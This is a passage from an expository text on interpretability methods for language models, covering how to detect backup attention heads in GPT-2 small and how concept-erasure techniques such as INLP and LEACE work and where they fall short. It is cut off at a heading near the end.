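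The sum can also miss backups that compensate for one another, because it covers only interactions between u and the primary set. Suppose the output is max(p, b₁, b₂) and the experimenter removes p. Removing b₁ as well doesn't change the output, because b₂ still supplies the same value, and removing b₂ instead has the same result. Both backups therefore score 0. In a real network that compensates only partially, each backup's effect would still grow somewhat after p is removed, but the more backups there are, the more they mask one another.

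### Results on GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary-and-John task, with the three main name movers as the primary set and the eight backups from Wang and colleagues as the right answers. The task is a good test case because the backups matter more once the name movers are gone. Removing the name movers alone lowers the margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the backups as well lowers it by a further 1.02, compared with 0.30 when the name movers are intact. The total drop of 1.30 is 1.9 times the 0.67 found by removing each of the eleven heads separately and adding up the damage. About half of the margin remains after the joint removal, so other components must also be able to promote the right name.

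They graded rankings of the 141 remaining heads by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the ranking | Network runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact network | 141 | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact network | 12 forward, 12 backward | 0.665 |
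| Removing each head after the name movers | 142 | 0.758 |
| Summed pairwise interactions with the name movers | 567 | 0.927 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 means that the backup scores higher in about 1,001 of the 1,064 pairs of a backup and another head. On average, eight other heads still score above each backup. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups, and six of the top twenty are. The ranking is good enough to produce a shortlist, but not to identify the backups on its own.

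The result depends mostly on comparing the network before and after the removal, not on the exact score or the use of zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues computed the best gradient-based score in both states and took the difference, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. Ablating with means, resampled values or random noise instead of zeros gave AUCs between 0.961 and 0.974.

More surprisingly, they reached 0.93 without removing anything, by ranking heads on how closely the length of their output rises and falls with the length of the name movers' output. This is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, which covers only measurements of each part separately. So the intact network contains clues to which heads are backups, though heads that are active together can't necessarily replace one another.

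The labels also limit what the test can show, because they come from a measurement similar to the one under test and depend on a chosen cut-off of eight heads. Some of the supposed errors may be real backups. An earlier version of the paper by Gong and colleagues lists two highly ranked heads outside the eight that direct 17% and 21% of their attention to the right name, compared with an average of 3% for other heads. Another, in layer 1, directs only 4% of its attention there, and its output doesn't grow when the name movers are removed, so it is probably an error.

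### Freezing the candidates

A high score means that the network depends more on a head after the primary set is removed, but the head's output may not have changed. To test whether it did, the experimenter saves each candidate's output in the intact network, then removes the primary set while holding the candidates at their saved outputs. If task performance drops further than it does when the candidates are free to respond, changes in their outputs were providing some of the compensation.

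Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads with the highest scores in this way, and the margin fell by a further 0.90. In an earlier version of the experiment, freezing the same number of random heads didn't lower it. When the earlier version removed the name movers one at a time, the backups' outputs grew to 1.02, then 1.08, then 1.15 times their original length. This looks more like a gradual response than a switch, although an average over prompts can hide abrupt changes.

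Freezing and co-ablation can disagree. Freezing misses backups whose own activity never changes. In the toy network, b is active at 1 before and after the removal of p, and only the factor that blocks it changes, so freezing b at 1 has no effect even though b supplies all of the compensation. But freezing can find counterweights, which co-ablation misses. A counterweight frozen at its original output keeps opposing a signal that is no longer there, and the margin falls.

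This may be one reason the two tests agree only weakly on individual heads. Gong and colleagues compared them in GPT-2 small for four kinds of primary set, with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation between a head's score and the damage from freezing it was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the name movers it was 0.20.

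### Results on other models

Nobody has documented a set of backup heads in any other model, so Gong and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and added the ten highest-scoring other heads. Removing all fourteen damaged the model's predictions of repeated tokens 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the four primary heads and ten random ones. The average over six model families was 6.7 times.

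However, the best gradient-based score on the intact network averaged 6.9, so the advantage seen on the name movers disappears here. An earlier version of the paper gives a possible explanation, which is that the induction heads all work at the same time, so the extra ones are not hidden and ordinary methods can find them. This would also fit Rushing and Nanda's observation that induction heads don't seem to have backups in the usual sense. Induction heads can still be highly redundant. In GPT-2 small, removing the primary induction heads lowered the log-probability of the repeated tokens by only 0.27, while also removing the heads found by co-ablation lowered it by 8.5. Removing random heads along with the primary ones lowered it by 0.81.

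### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Missing backups make a circuit incomplete, and Wang and colleagues gave this a formal definition. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average margin when the experimenter knocks out everything else. For a set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and a complete circuit keeps this small for every choice of K. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so it looks like a full explanation. Setting K = C₁ leaves the proposed circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly through C₂.

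A circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, too many to test individually. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same function, and a greedy search for subsets that produced large gaps. Only the greedy search found the large gaps, described earlier, in their own circuit. Most of the subsets it found contained heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation. A circuit that passes on random subsets may still be incomplete, and a failure shows that something is missing but not what it is.

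Minimality is a related test for unnecessary parts of the circuit. For every head in the circuit, the experimenter looks for a set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changes the circuit's margin. Removing only the head itself would make every redundant head look unnecessary, so the test removes its substitutes first. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original margin.

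Gong and colleagues used co-ablation to choose heads to add to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured how differently the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The difference was 0.47 before any heads were added. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. The documented backups reduced it only to 0.30. The heads that mattered most after the name movers were removed reduced it furthest, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the backups. A small difference is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

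The reverse test, a knock-out, gives a weaker result. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with eight selected heads, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average difference was 0.99 for the heads found by co-ablation, a modest improvement over 1.24 for random heads. It was 2.70 for the best gradient-based selection, which included heads that the task always needs. Removing that selection cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 71% for the documented backups. Choosing heads by how much damage their removal causes tends to lead to this mistake.

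### Pairs, greedy removal and Shapley values

Conditional co-ablation requires a known primary set. Without one, an experimenter could remove every pair of heads, which takes 10,296 joint removals in GPT-2 small. This would find both members of a redundant pair but miss any group of three in which each part can replace the others. When the primaries are known, the pairwise version needs only 567 runs and performs almost as well, with an AUC of 0.927. Higher-order interactions therefore add little to finding the backups on this task.

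Greedy removal takes out the component whose removal does the most damage, measures all the others again, and repeats. Removing eleven of the 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 134 = 1,529 runs. Measuring again after each step can reveal a backup once the primary is gone, but greedy removal may never remove the primary. In the toy network, it removes c first, and removing p then does as little damage as removing n.

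Repetition is better used to add the backups found by co-ablation to the primary set and then search for more. The measurements on the intact network stay valid, so each new round takes only about one run per remaining candidate. Repetition also helps when the aim is to prune heads without harming the model. In an earlier version of the paper by Gong and colleagues, removing half of GPT-2 small's heads in a fixed order gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 112.6, while updating the scores after each removal gave 80.6.

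The Shapley value, from game theory, needs no primary set. It averages a part's effect over every combination of the other parts that could be present. With n parts, and with v(T) as the score when only the parts in T are present,

φ(u) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {u}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T that doesn't include u. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding irrelevant parts doesn't change the other parts' values. If we leave out c, we can therefore find the values in the toy network from p and b alone. Part p adds 2 when b is absent and 0 when b is present, each with weight ½, so its value is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for b, and n gets 0.

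The Shapley values add up to the full output of 2 and reveal both redundant parts, p and b, which removing one part at a time would miss. But p and b each get the same value as a part that adds 1 in every combination. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes this point about paths through a network, where a full account of one path among k requires its effect in all 2^(k−1) contexts and the Shapley value is only the mean of those effects.

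Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has 2¹⁴³ contexts, so experimenters have to sample. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which chooses adaptively where to sample. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to outputs with many dimensions, so a unit's contribution in a face-generating network is an array the size of the images. Off-distribution activity remains a problem with sampling. The formula gives every size of T the same total weight, so about half the weight falls on networks that are missing at least half of their other parts. A head's behavior in such a damaged network may be weak evidence of its normal role.

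### When the primary set is wrong or incomplete

If the experimenter mistakenly takes the irrelevant part n as the primary, removing it changes nothing and every score is 0. Taking the backup as the primary causes a less obvious error. Removing p from the toy network has no effect while b is present and an effect of 2 once b is gone, so p gets the same score that b got when p was taken as the primary. The score shows that each part can compensate for the other's removal, but not which of them the intact network uses. The experimenter has to establish that separately, for example by measuring direct effects.

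Gong and colleagues also tested wrong primary sets in GPT-2 small. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40 for the backups, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups don't become more important after just any damage of similar size. The normalisation step isn't responsible for the result either, since the backups stood out more clearly when the researchers froze it.

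Leaving name movers out of the primary set did much less harm. The AUC was 0.94 with only one of the three in the set and 0.97 with two. We can't count on this elsewhere. For example, if the output is max(p₁, p₂, b) and the experimenter knows only about p₁, then p₂ and b each compensate for the loss of the other, so both score 0.

Including too many heads in the primary set can be worse than including too few, and Gong and colleagues found that the results are sensitive to heads from outside the circuit. One possible explanation is that the primary set includes a head that both the name movers and their backups need for their input. Removing the set then disables the backups too, so removing a backup afterwards has no effect and the backup looks irrelevant.

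In practice, the primary set often comes from an automatic method that makes errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Gong and colleagues used the top three heads from a gradient-based method as the primary set. Removing them lowered the margin by 1.28. Also removing four heads found by co-ablation increased the drop to 3.11, compared with 1.69 for four random heads. But the gradient method's next four heads did as well as the co-ablation heads on a test of how well the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. When the starting set was noisy, the heads found by co-ablation were also less clearly dormant than the backups of the real name movers.

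## Removing every linear trace of a concept

The tests described so far remove heads or other components and look for the ones that compensate. Redundancy can also occur inside a single activation vector, where several directions may carry the same concept regardless of which components wrote them. If an experimenter projects out only one of these directions, later layers may still read the concept from the others. Concept erasure methods try to remove them all. Most of them target linear traces, meaning anything a linear classifier could use. (Such a classifier adds up the activations with fixed weights and bases its decision on the total.)

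### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the classifier's direction, so that the classifier gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, return to step 2.

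Each round removes one direction for a concept with two values, and can remove one direction per value for a concept with more. Repetition is necessary because a new classifier can often still predict the concept better than chance after the first projection.

An example from Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, shows why. Let S and N be independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of S, and the network has two activations, S + N and N. The direction (1, −1) recovers S exactly, because (S + N) − N = S. Projecting it out leaves both activations equal to S/2 + N, which is proportional to S + 2N. This remainder has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S, so its sign matches the label with probability

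½ + arcsin(1/√5)/π ≈ 0.65.

A second classifier therefore predicts the label better than chance, so INLP removes a second direction, (1, 1). Removing both directions erases both activations, although the label had only one source.

The first projection fails because the best direction for reading S differs from the direction in which S changes the activations. Changing S moves only the first activation, so S lies along (1, 0). The classifier uses the second activation only to cancel the noise in the first. Projecting out (1, −1) therefore moves half of S's contribution from the first activation to the second.

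### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned INLP into a knock-out test. The researchers erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In their first experiment the word was visible in the input, so the intact model was right about 94% of the time.

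| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, random directions removed | Accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
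| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, how accurately a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much erasing it hurt performance.

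The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. INLP deleted all but 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal alone was enough to ruin the model. Only 5 of the 87 lost points go beyond the control. Elazar and colleagues also tried giving the erased property back. They attached a learned vector for the correct label to each activation and retrained the word predictor. For coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, but for grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure must have destroyed other information too. (Even the recoveries look slightly better than they are, because the same retraining adds 3 to 4 points when nothing has been erased.)

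The pattern of errors is better evidence that the erasure removed part of speech. In a second experiment, with the word hidden, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while the random control gave 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. On nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and random removal accounts for almost half of that fall. BERT also began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". We would expect this pattern from losing part of speech, because knowing that the hidden word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

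### LEACE

INLP works by trial and error. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every component of the vector must have zero covariance with the label. The result holds for convex losses, which include those normally used to train linear classifiers. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced each activation vector with the average for its class. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

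Many edits satisfy this criterion. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. P then projects the whitened activations onto the directions in which they covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

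For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let d be the difference between the two class averages and w the direction that linear regression finds for predicting the label, scaled so that w·d = 1. Then

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ)] d.

LEACE reads the concept along one direction, w, and subtracts it along another, d. In the example, w is (1, −1) and d points along (1, 0), so LEACE reads S exactly and subtracts it from the first activation, which leaves (N, N).

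A simpler method, mean projection, deletes everything along d. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection made gender about equally hard for a linear classifier to read and disturbed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after it had already made gender unreadable, which suggests that many of its removals damaged other information unnecessarily.

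The example allows an exact comparison of the methods:

| Edit | What is left of (S + N, N) | Average squared change | Best linear prediction of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | 0.5 | 65% |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, N) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (N, N) | 1 | 50% |

The differences are much larger in BERT. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where part of speech matters. Erasing it from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP's result can't be attributed to part of speech, because the method had deleted nearly half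 of the activation space.

### Why the number of erased directions doesn't count encodings

INLP can remove many directions for one concept, but these are not necessarily separate encodings. According to Jin and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues described protected attributes such as gender as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of directions. In *Interpreting physics in video world models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) took a similar count as a sign that video models spread physical variables over many dimensions.

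Jin and colleagues prove that the number of directions INLP removes can change even when the information in the activations doesn't. They generalise the example to activations (S + aN, N), where a sets how much noise enters the first activation. A least-squares version of INLP stops after one direction when a = 0 but needs two for any other value of a. Yet both sets of activations contain the same information, because we can turn either into the other by adding a multiple of the second activation to the first. In every case S is the only source, and one well-chosen edit can erase it.

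In practice, the count also depends on when the experimenter stops. The remainder predicts the label best when a = 1. At a = 0.25 it predicts the label correctly only about 57% of the time, which a test on a small sample could miss. Jin and colleagues ran a published INLP procedure on simulated activations that encode an angle by its sine and cosine, with 4,000 examples per run. The procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs without mixing, and in all 20 at a = 0.25. At a = 1 it continued for an average of 5.75 rounds, even though they cut off two of the runs at eight. The activations had only four dimensions and each round could remove two, so 5.75 rounds is too many to be a count of encodings.

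They found the same dependence in a real network, V-JEPA2, which learns from video. They used its activations to predict whether a hand in an image was touching an object, and scored the predictions by AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. They then mixed the activations with reversible transformations that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. Before any erasure, the AUC was 0.822 with or without mixing. After they removed ten directions, it was 0.665 for the original activations and averaged 0.776 for the mixed ones, which scored higher in all 25 comparisons.

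INLP's result depends on the coordinates because its projection removes whatever lies at right angles to the part it keeps, and mixing the coordinates changes which directions are at right angles. When Jin and colleagues defined right angles by the activations' covariance, the result no longer changed. LEACE also avoids the problem because its edit is the smallest under every such definition of distance. A researcher may still have reasons to study the network's original coordinates, but the count then describes the concept in those coordinates, under one classifier and stopping rule.

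A low count is also unreliable. Suppose the two activations are S + M and S + N, where M and N are independent noise of the same strength as S. Each activation is a noisy copy of S that predicts the label 75% of the time on its own, so a network could lose either one and still use the other. The best classifier adds them, using the direction (1, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves (M − N)/2 and its negative, which contain no trace of S. INLP therefore stops after one direction, although there are two copies.

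Even LEACE can leave a concept partly readable if the experimenter estimates it from too few examples. Jin and colleagues simulated 1,024 activations, only one of which determined the label. After mean projection, which should need to remove just one direction, a new classifier reached an AUC of 0.881 when they estimated that direction from 100 examples and 0.572 when they used 8,000. A researcher could easily mistake this remaining signal for a second encoding. Testing on the examples used to fit the eraser hides the problem, because fitting makes the class averages equal on those examples and so the new classifier learns nothing from them.

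### Dropout probes

Redundancy inside a vector can also cause experiments that edit a concept without deleting it to miss the model's use of that concept. In an earlier study, Tucker and colleagues trained probes to read a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT, then changed the activations until the probe read a different structure. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, this had no effect on the answers. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) suspected that the probes were the reason. If an activation vector contains two copies of the structure, a probe may learn to read only one while the model uses only the other, so the edit changes the copy that the model doesn't use.

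To fix this, they trained the probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the activations at each step. Because any copy might be missing, the probe learns to read all of them, and an edit guided by the probe changes all of them.

To check for redundancy, they estimated how much information BERT's fourth layer carries about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. For the original BERT, the first 384 activations carried 2.2 nats, the other 384 carried 2.6, and all 768 together carried 2.7. Most of the information about depth must therefore be present in both halves. The figures were similar for the question-answering model and for a third model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

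This shows redundancy between activations, but not that BERT has two encodings. If a network encodes a single quantity along one direction that involves all 768 activations, both halves of the activations will contain it. Rotating the coordinates so that one axis lies along that direction would remove the overlap, for the same reason that mixing changes the erasure count.

The interventions are more informative. Tucker and colleagues used 243 ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". The gap takes "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were" if the girl and the dog are both tall. Edits towards the second structure should therefore raise the probability of plural verbs. Edits using ordinary probes for the distance between words in the tree had this effect, but those using ordinary probes for depth had almost none. When 40% of the activations were hidden during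 training, both kinds of probe produced a clear effect.

They then returned to the question-answering model with prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The ordinary depth probes gave noisy results. Dropout probes moved the answers in the direction the new structure implied in all three sets of ambiguous prompts. On another 288 prompts, editing in the correct structure improved the model's answers. In the two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, edits with either kind of probe never changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%.

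Dropout made the probes worse at reading grammatical structure, so better reading can't explain the larger effects. Larger edits might explain part of them, because Tucker and colleagues matched the edits by how well they satisfied the probe, not by how far they moved the activations. But size alone wouldn't explain why the edits favoured "were" for one structure and "was" for the other. The null result for the last two models is harder to interpret. Both gave the same answer to every ambiguous prompt, so these prompts may have been unable to show an effect.

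### Nonlinear traces and correlated information

LEACE doesn't guarantee that nonlinear classifiers can't detect the concept. Suppose an activation x is always 0 for one class and equally often +1 and −1 for the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE doesn't change the activation. But if two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), their sum is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second, so a linear classifier can detect the concept perfectly in that layer.

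*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an AUC above chance even when its average is the same for both classes. For example, suppose the score is always 0 for one class, and for the other it is 1 90% of the time and −9 the remaining 10%. Both averages are 0, but the second class ranks higher 90% of the time.

In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) looked for such leftovers in BERT's word vectors after using RLACE, another linear eraser, to remove gender from words that aren't explicitly gendered, such as "engineer" and "lipstick". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly below chance. Two measures that don't use a trained classifier barely changed. A score for how differently the two groups of words relate to career and family fell from 1.17 to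 1.13, and the correlation between a word's original lean and the proportion of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the bias survives in nonlinear form. Alternatively, the neighbours may share more than gender. "Lipstick" and "pink" both appear in writing about fashion, so they may stay close even after a perfect erasure of gender, and a measure based on neighbours would still detect the stereotype.

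In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that correlations of this kind make zero remaining information the wrong goal. In their example, a language uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next therefore means knowing its number, so removing every trace of number would also require removing the verb's identity. They instead combine what remains of one activation after erasure with the erased part of activations from other contexts. This breaks the correlation, so they can measure how much information about number the model still gets from the remainder when it predicts a word. They acknowledge that the combined activations are off-distribution.

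By this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about verb number from GPT-2 large using a single direction. The average over the concepts and models Guerner and colleagues tested was 64%. They could not tell whether the rest remained because the concepts are partly nonlinear or because correlated features kept LEACE from finding the right direction.

Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then measured the gap between how often a classifier recognised the profession of women and of men in the same job. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the erased representations. LEACE makes the average representation the same for all women and all men, but does not do this within each profession. If female nurses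 average higher than male nurses along some direction, and female surgeons average lower than male surgeons, the differences can cancel across the dataset but remain within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats equal averages within each such group as a separate requirement.

Some erasers use nonlinear classifiers instead. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then follows its gradients to move each activation to a point where the network can no longer predict it. This method also avoids shrinking the activations towards zero, which INLP's repeated projections do. But no one has a general guarantee for nonlinear erasure. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one family of nonlinear classifiers tend to fail against another. They suspect that the general problem is intractable, since a network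 could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

### Later layers that recompute the concept

Nonlinear traces matter for knock-outs because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible, the probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 points after an erasure at one of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points after an erasure at a later layer. When the word was hidden, the early erasures had the lasting effect instead. After an erasure at layer 2, no later probe exceeded 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common category.

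A likely reason for the difference is that later layers can recompute that "table" is a noun if the activations still encode the word itself. When the word is hidden, the network has to infer its category from the context, and the early layers may compute part of the answer. Whatever the reason, a behaviour that survives erasure at one layer may depend on a concept that the network has computed again. This would look like redundancy even if the activations at the erased layer did not contain a second linear encoding.

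Belrose and colleagues prevent this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the erasers in layer order, each to the activations that the earlier edits produce, because an eraser fitted to the intact network may miss information that a later layer recomputes. INLP doesn't work for this because its accumulated damage turns the output into gibberish. The table gives the prediction loss, in bits per byte of text, for four of their seven models after scrubbing part of speech. SAL is an older eraser that ignores correlations between activations, and the last column gives the loss when predictions use only the frequency of each token.

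| Model | Intact | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, and they attribute SAL's larger effect to collateral damage. LEACE probably causes some too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict common words more often than rare ones, so the edits must have disrupted something else, perhaps by giving later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

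The random control doesn't rule this out, because it has the same weakness as Oskin's comparison with a random direction. On average, 17 random directions out of 768 contain only about 2% of the activations' variance, and even less in larger models, while directions tied to part of speech may contain far more. Jin and colleagues cite Rozanova and colleagues (2023), who found that amnesic probing can give unclear results when the erased subspace is small relative to the activation space and random draws vary widely. Jin and colleagues also removed random subspaces with the same variance as the erased one, and subspaces found by running the procedure on shuffled labels, which show how much damage the procedure does when the labels contain no information about the concept.

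## Testing whether two encodings of a concept are the same

An eraser fitted to activations from one context doesn't show whether the network uses the same encoding in another. If a model represents "plural" along one direction in nouns and along another in verbs, removing the noun direction leaves the verb direction in place.

Two kinds of experiment can distinguish shared encodings from divergent ones. In a transfer test, the experimenter fits an eraser in one context and applies it in another. In a conflict test, the experimenter makes encodings that normally agree indicate different answers, then checks which answer the network gives.

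### The transfer test

Suppose a network needs the same concept for tasks in two contexts, A and B. The experimenter fits one eraser to activations from A and another to activations from B, applies each eraser in both contexts, and measures the drop in task accuracy. The results form a two-by-two table. The three example tables below use invented figures, in percentage points.

| Invented network | Eraser learned in | Damage in A | Damage in B |
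|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoding | A | 30 | 29 |
| Shared encoding | B | 28 | 31 |
| Separate encodings | A | 30 | 1 |
| Separate encodings | B | 0 | 31 |
| Partial overlap | A | 30 | 14 |
| Partial overlap | B | 12 | 31 |

An eraser learned in either context has the same effect in both if they share an encoding, but does damage only in the context where it was learned if the encodings are separate.

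If two encodings partly overlap, knocking out one removes part of the other's signal. Suppose the network reads the concept along unit vector a in context A and along unit vector b in context B. Projecting out a leaves a fraction 1 − (a·b)² of the signal along b. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, the signal in B falls by half, and if they are 80 degrees apart, it falls by only 3%. Accuracy alone can make partial overlap look like separation, so it is safer to report margins as well.

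The crossed cells, where the eraser comes from the other context, mean little unless both matched cells show damage. If A's eraser causes no damage in A, it may have missed the encoding. If B's eraser causes no damage in B, the network may not use the concept there, at least at that layer, in which case A's eraser would have nothing to damage.

Damage in a crossed cell doesn't prove that the encoding is shared, either. A plain projection deletes B's average along A's direction, which later layers may rely on, so the experimenter should restore that average. The eraser may also remove some other property that B needs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a control for this, taken from Harding. Under this control, an edit to one property counts as clean with respect to another if probes for the other property still make roughly the same predictions.

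### Number in nouns and verbs

In 2022, Lasri and colleagues ran an early transfer test, using INLP to erase grammatical number from BERT. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb, and checked whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", "goes" should be more probable than "go", even though the plural "keys" is closer to the gap. They learned erasers at every layer for nouns, visible verbs, hidden verbs, and a mixture of these. They then applied each eraser at the subject noun or the position of the hidden verb.

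| Eraser learned on | Accuracy lost at the noun, layers 0–5 | Accuracy lost at the hidden verb, layers 10–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 27 to 32 points | Little or none |
| Hidden verbs | Little or none | 23 to 33 points |

This is the pattern expected from separate encodings. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any processing, and by at most 1 point in later layers. INLP removed up to 70 directions per layer, but removing too many should increase the damage in the crossed cells, so their near-zero values are more convincing. The main reservation is that Lasri and colleagues measured accuracy, which might not reveal a partial overlap.

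The layers in the table differ because number information moves through the network. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the hidden verb lowered accuracy substantially only from layer 9. At layer 8, the matched erasers lowered accuracy by 4 points at the noun and not at all at the verb, so an experimenter who tested only that layer would have learned almost nothing. Most of the number information travels from noun to verb through other positions. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points, but when they stopped every position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40.

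This movement also makes one comparison weaker than the others. The hidden verb's position acquires number only gradually over the first seven layers, so an eraser learned there in an early layer may have little number information to remove. Visible verbs carry number from the start, and their erasers also left the noun's number information intact.

The angles between the probes would have been a poor substitute for this test. In the first six layers, the probes for nouns and visible verbs pointed in roughly opposite directions. If the encodings were exactly opposite, they would share one axis, and projecting out one would delete the other. The verb erasers didn't hurt performance at the noun, so the encodings can't have been exactly opposite.

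A single probe could read number from both nouns and verbs even if they encoded it on different axes. Suppose that singular and plural nouns have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and singular and plural verbs have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) reads number perfectly from both. Projecting it out turns a singular noun into (0.5, −0.5) and a singular verb into (−0.5, 0.5). In an equal mixture of nouns and verbs, the singular and plural averages are now both zero, so a linear classifier trained on the mixture cannot recover number, but half of each signal remains on its original axis. This may partly explain why the eraser that Lasri and colleagues learned on a mixture hurt BERT's performance when applied at the noun but had little effect at the hidden verb.

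### Why separate encodings are not backups

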